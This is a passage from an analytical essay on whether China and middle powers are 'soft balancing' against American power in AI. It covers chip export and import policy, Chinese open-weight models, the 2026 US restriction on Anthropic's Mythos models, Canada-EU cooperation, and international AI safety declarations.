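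The choice of targets also suggests that China was trying to win a trade dispute rather than recruit partners against American power. A state seeking such partners would have had good reason to spare Europe, Japan and South Korea, whose companies also needed the metals. The October rules applied to them too, which gave their governments a reason to look for suppliers outside China. Each use of such controls weakens China's future leverage by encouraging customers to find other suppliers, but a government can accept that loss to win a dispute.

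### Refusing American chips

China's limits on buying American chips are harder to explain, because China needed them. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Within weeks China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks, and officials were discouraging purchases. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

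The pattern continued with Nvidia's H200 chip. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told customs agents the chip was not allowed into the country, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch of imports for some companies. China seems to have been rationing American chips, letting in enough to keep its AI companies competitive while preserving demand for chips from domestic producers such as Huawei.

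This policy has delayed AI development and required subsidies. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for the training. Chinese chips also used more electricity for the same work, and the newspaper reported that some local governments cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used them. China had little compute to spare because it had far less than the United States. The guideline on price applies here because China gave up speed in a technology it considers essential so that Washington would have less power over it later.

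Economic interest explains part of this. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and adopted ambitious self-sufficiency targets the next year, well before the American controls on AI chips. Governments have long kept out foreign competitors to help young domestic industries grow, and Huawei benefits from this policy regardless of any concern about American power. But governments do not usually sacrifice a larger and faster-growing industry, in this case the AI companies, to help its suppliers. Fear of another cut-off better explains that choice.

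Brooks and Wohlforth's question about Russian arms sales also applies here. If American power fell sharply, China would probably still want a chip industry, just as Russia would still have wanted arms customers. But China would have much less reason to make its companies use worse chips while that industry develops.

Chip independence passes the test, but it may be internal rather than soft balancing, because Chinese chips have military uses. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that war was evolving towards "intelligentized" forms, meaning warfare shaped by AI. Its official defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025. A domestic supply of chips would let its armed forces develop AI systems without American permission, and to that extent chip independence is hard balancing.

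Most of the chips, however, will run shopping, search and office software, and selling some to the army does not make a chip factory an arms programme. This civilian part fits Pape's idea of economic strengthening but falls outside Paul's 2018 definition. It is also less clear than it seems that the military part counts as balancing, because much of China's military effort concerns Taiwan. That aim, like the one behind the Russian weapons, is older than American primacy.

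### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies now produce the best ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the leading one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months in cybersecurity.

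Foreign users have adopted these models quickly. One study found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and the American company Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service.

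These models could reduce American influence in a way WAICO cannot. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, and American companies lose a customer they might otherwise have been able to cut off. But many users run Chinese models on Nvidia chips, so they still depend on American hardware.

The companies have commercial reasons to give models away. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a popular free model attracts developers who may rent its servers. A lesser-known company can win users who would never have paid to try its product. Free release also suits companies that are short of chips, because users supply the computing power to run the models.

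The companies' behavior supports this explanation. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, and Baidu released its main models openly only in 2025, after DeepSeek's success had made paid access harder to sell. Alibaba became less open that September, when it kept its most capable model, Qwen3-Max, closed. If the state had been directing releases to weaken American companies, it would presumably have wanted the strongest models released openly first.

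The Chinese government has supported the release of open models more than it has directed it. In 2025 it endorsed open-source AI in its plan for global governance and in its domestic "AI Plus" programme, and WAICO has since made open-source AI part of its work. But Alibaba had already been releasing Qwen models since 2023. Beijing can take diplomatic credit for a practice that companies started for their own reasons and that costs the state very little. Economic interest explains the releases better than balancing does, even if they end up limiting American power more than a deliberate policy would have.

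American officials dispute how much of this achievement is China's own. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

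How far the models could limit American power depends partly on who is right. If the American official is, Chinese developers still need access to the companies whose influence their models reduce, and the United States could widen the gap again by blocking that access. If distillation is only one factor, blocking it would slow them down less. Either way, companies ordinarily copy competitors' products to save money, so copying is little evidence of whether they fear American power.

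## Middle powers: coalitions, shared computing and deals with Washington

Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states are important in technology or finance, but none can match the United States or China in AI. Most are American allies or partners, and the chip controls on China were not aimed at them. In June 2026, however, the American government briefly cut off their access to two of the most capable AI models. None of these states calls its response soft balancing, so the label is again an interpretation.

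### Losing access to Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company let about 50 organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not list the countries, but Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, citing the *Financial Times*, named fourteen, including Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. The newspaper also listed NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

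Governments without access had a practical reason to worry. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Hospitals and power companies that could not check their software before then would be easier to attack.

On 12 June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The EU lost the access it had been offered only days before, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed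 signals* (2026).

The administration then let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The administration lifted the ban on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still working out which foreign partners could use Mythos.

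The administration was probably not trying to weaken its allies. Chatham House, a London research institute, attributes the reversals partly to worry about China and partly to confusion about what the models could do. But allies lost access whatever the motive. The episode meets two of Paul's conditions for soft balancing: American conduct caused concern without threatening anyone's sovereignty, and the United States was supplying something that nobody else could easily replace.

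### Canada and the Montreal summit

Canada had reason for concern well before June. Prime Minister Mark Carney won an April 2025 election dominated by President Trump's tariffs and talk of annexing Canada. Annexation talk comes closer to a threat to sovereignty than anything France or Germany faced over Iraq. It also makes standing up to Washington a way to win votes in Canada, which is one of the critics' rival explanations for such resistance.

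On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) puts this at about US$1.14 billion. Carney said that sovereignty now depended on the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms". In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030. The Prime Minister of Canada's office (2026) lists these terms in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, which also names Nvidia among the private investors. A government could want all of this for the jobs alone, and Nvidia, an American company, apparently did not regard the plan as a threat,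 since it invested too.

The next day, at a summit in Montreal, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". Canada joined EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, which has 14 supercomputers. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a very powerful machine in Germany (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canada also plans its own C$890 million public supercomputer, which might later join the network.

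The two sides also agreed to work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments, and to plan a new data cable across the Atlantic. About 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. But Scott (2026) points out in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* that only three of the technology measures had got beyond the proposal stage: the supercomputing membership, a completed negotiation on digital trade and an agreement between competition authorities.

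The joint statement by Canada and the European Union, European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), expresses regret over American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, contrary to Scott's claim that neither side referred explicitly to the United States. It is vaguer on technology, and lists "geopolitical tensions" and "economic fragmentation" among the reasons for the alliance.

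The summit is the coalition measure closest to what Pape called economic strengthening, because the partners are pooling computing power partly to depend less on American companies. This pooling does not constrain the United States, and it offers only limited self-protection because JUPITER runs on about 24,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company.

### Agreements about AI risk

On 9 November President Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting of politicians, company heads and researchers. Ten companies and six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine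 governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added.

Developers that signed the declaration promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signers are to share warnings about serious incidents, but they have agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for doing so. The declaration sets no penalties. It also sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

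The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but Macron was plainly trying to involve Americans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft voluntarily accepted the same commitments as the French company Mistral. The signers were concerned about dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, which could come from any country's models. The Paris Call is therefore a weak agreement about AI risk.

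Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting that Britain wants to take a similar agenda to the G20, the group of large economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027. Three weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham said he worried that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so the compact needs their agreement. A government trying to restrain American power would probably not choose an institution where the United States could block it.

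Under soft balancing theory, the United Nations is the first place to look, given the Security Council's role over Iraq. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a 40-member scientific panel to report each year on AI's risks and opportunities. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was not for the United Nations to dictate.

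The lopsided vote is weak evidence of a coalition against Washington, even though American allies in Europe and Asia joined the majority. The panel only assesses evidence. It cannot inspect an American company or delay an American policy, and its task does not single out American models. The United States may have voted no because it feared that the reports would later lead to binding rules, but that fear would explain little about why 117 other countries wanted scientific advice.

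### Deals with Washington

Some governments made deals with Washington. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle, using Nvidia chips. In return, the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

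In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its own pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. These pledges cover much more than AI, and both countries may end up investing less than they promised.

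In this case of bandwagoning, the UAE gave up Chinese technology to get American technology. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company had begun removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments.

The United States has tried to extend such arrangements to other countries. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department set up a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, which combine chips, cloud services, models and applications from American-led groups of companies. Buyers can get help from American government lenders. The order's stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, but a country that buys the whole package depends on American companies for every part of it.

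The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which coordinates supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off its models on the American government's orders, so an EU that was balancing against the United States should have stayed out.

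In mid-November, officials from ten countries signed another Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology from theft and misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the UAE, Qatar, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the signers. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Japan and the United Kingdom had signed the Paris Call days before and apparently saw no conflict between the two.

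Washington may not always allow that. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter. According to Brookings, it would bar members of Pax Silica from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was the Chinese-led WAICO, which Kazakhstan had joined along with Pax Silica. But the draft doesn't mention China, and Brookings notes that the wording could equally cover a project among American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

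### What analysts advise

Chatham House's research paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers governments four options. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. Aligning is bandwagoning, and specialising mainly gives a country something to bargain with. Shared sovereignty could become balancing if the partners used their combined weight against the United States, but the paper recommends it as a way to gain influence over a technology that two countries dominate.

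Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, think the right choice depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, they build four scenarios from the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the result is "Chokepoint World", in which Washington has the means and the incentive to restrict its best models. The other scenarios are called "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

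The Carnegie group's most general advice is to control something that American AI companies need, because such leverage is useful in almost every scenario. This is closest to policy bargaining, because a country uses the leverage to keep buying American models, which need not reduce American power.

Brookings, by contrast, advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against using their chipmaking machines, materials and memory as leverage. The American industry cannot do without these supplies, but using them this way would invite a confrontation. Brookings' alternative, "modular sovereignty", is mostly hedging. Middle powers would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, keep control of their own applications, and continue buying from American suppliers. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where American companies are less entrenched.

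The Carnegie group is surely right that leverage helps, but the middle powers' threat to withhold equipment may be harder to carry out than it looks. American export controls also cover some of this foreign-made equipment, so Washington has a say over part of what they would withhold.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have technical ability and ties to both superpowers. Tran argues that because AI systems are hard to see inside, neither superpower can reliably verify the other's systems or promises, so a third country that both trust can gain influence by certifying and auditing AI. Such countries delay commitments, align with one side on selected issues, and broker common standards. This strategy combines hedging with mediation. A broker needs good relations with both sides, so it has a reason not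 to balance against either.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best AI to their governments and economies. This makes economic sense, but it requires continued access to that AI. They published the paper in February, four months before the American ban showed how quickly that access could end.

### What independence would cost

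In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimated that it would cost middle powers around $500 billion over four years to build frontier models jointly. Brookings estimates that even its narrower industrial programme would need several hundred billion dollars, but the most plausible European and national funds can supply tens of billions. Five American companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure, and Canada's whole stake in Cohere equals about fourteen hours of that spending.

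Besides the expense, an independent coalition could face American retaliation. Brookings expects that the United States might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security ties to discourage members. This bears on Paul's remaining condition, that the dominant state cannot easily retaliate. The United States had no easy way to punish France for threatening a veto over Iraq. In AI, however, it licenses the chips that any rival project would need, and it can refuse them to one country at a time.

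The projects that governments describe as sovereign have mostly avoided the problem by keeping their American suppliers. Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories with money from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. South Korea, whose government says the country produced eight notable models in 2025 compared with 59 for the United States, has arranged to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips.

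In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Carney's government dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Canada judged that the tax was not worth the damage to its trade, even though taxing American companies is a milder step than doing without them.

A few governments are giving up American products. France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would stop using Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027 and move to a state-built video service. It cited security and independence, but it also expected to save on licences, and video calls do not need the most advanced chips. It is hard to find a middle power that has made a comparable sacrifice in AI.

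When China turned away Nvidia chips, it could use Huawei's instead, but the middle powers have no such company of their own. Buying from Huawei would make them dependent on China, and the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American export rules.
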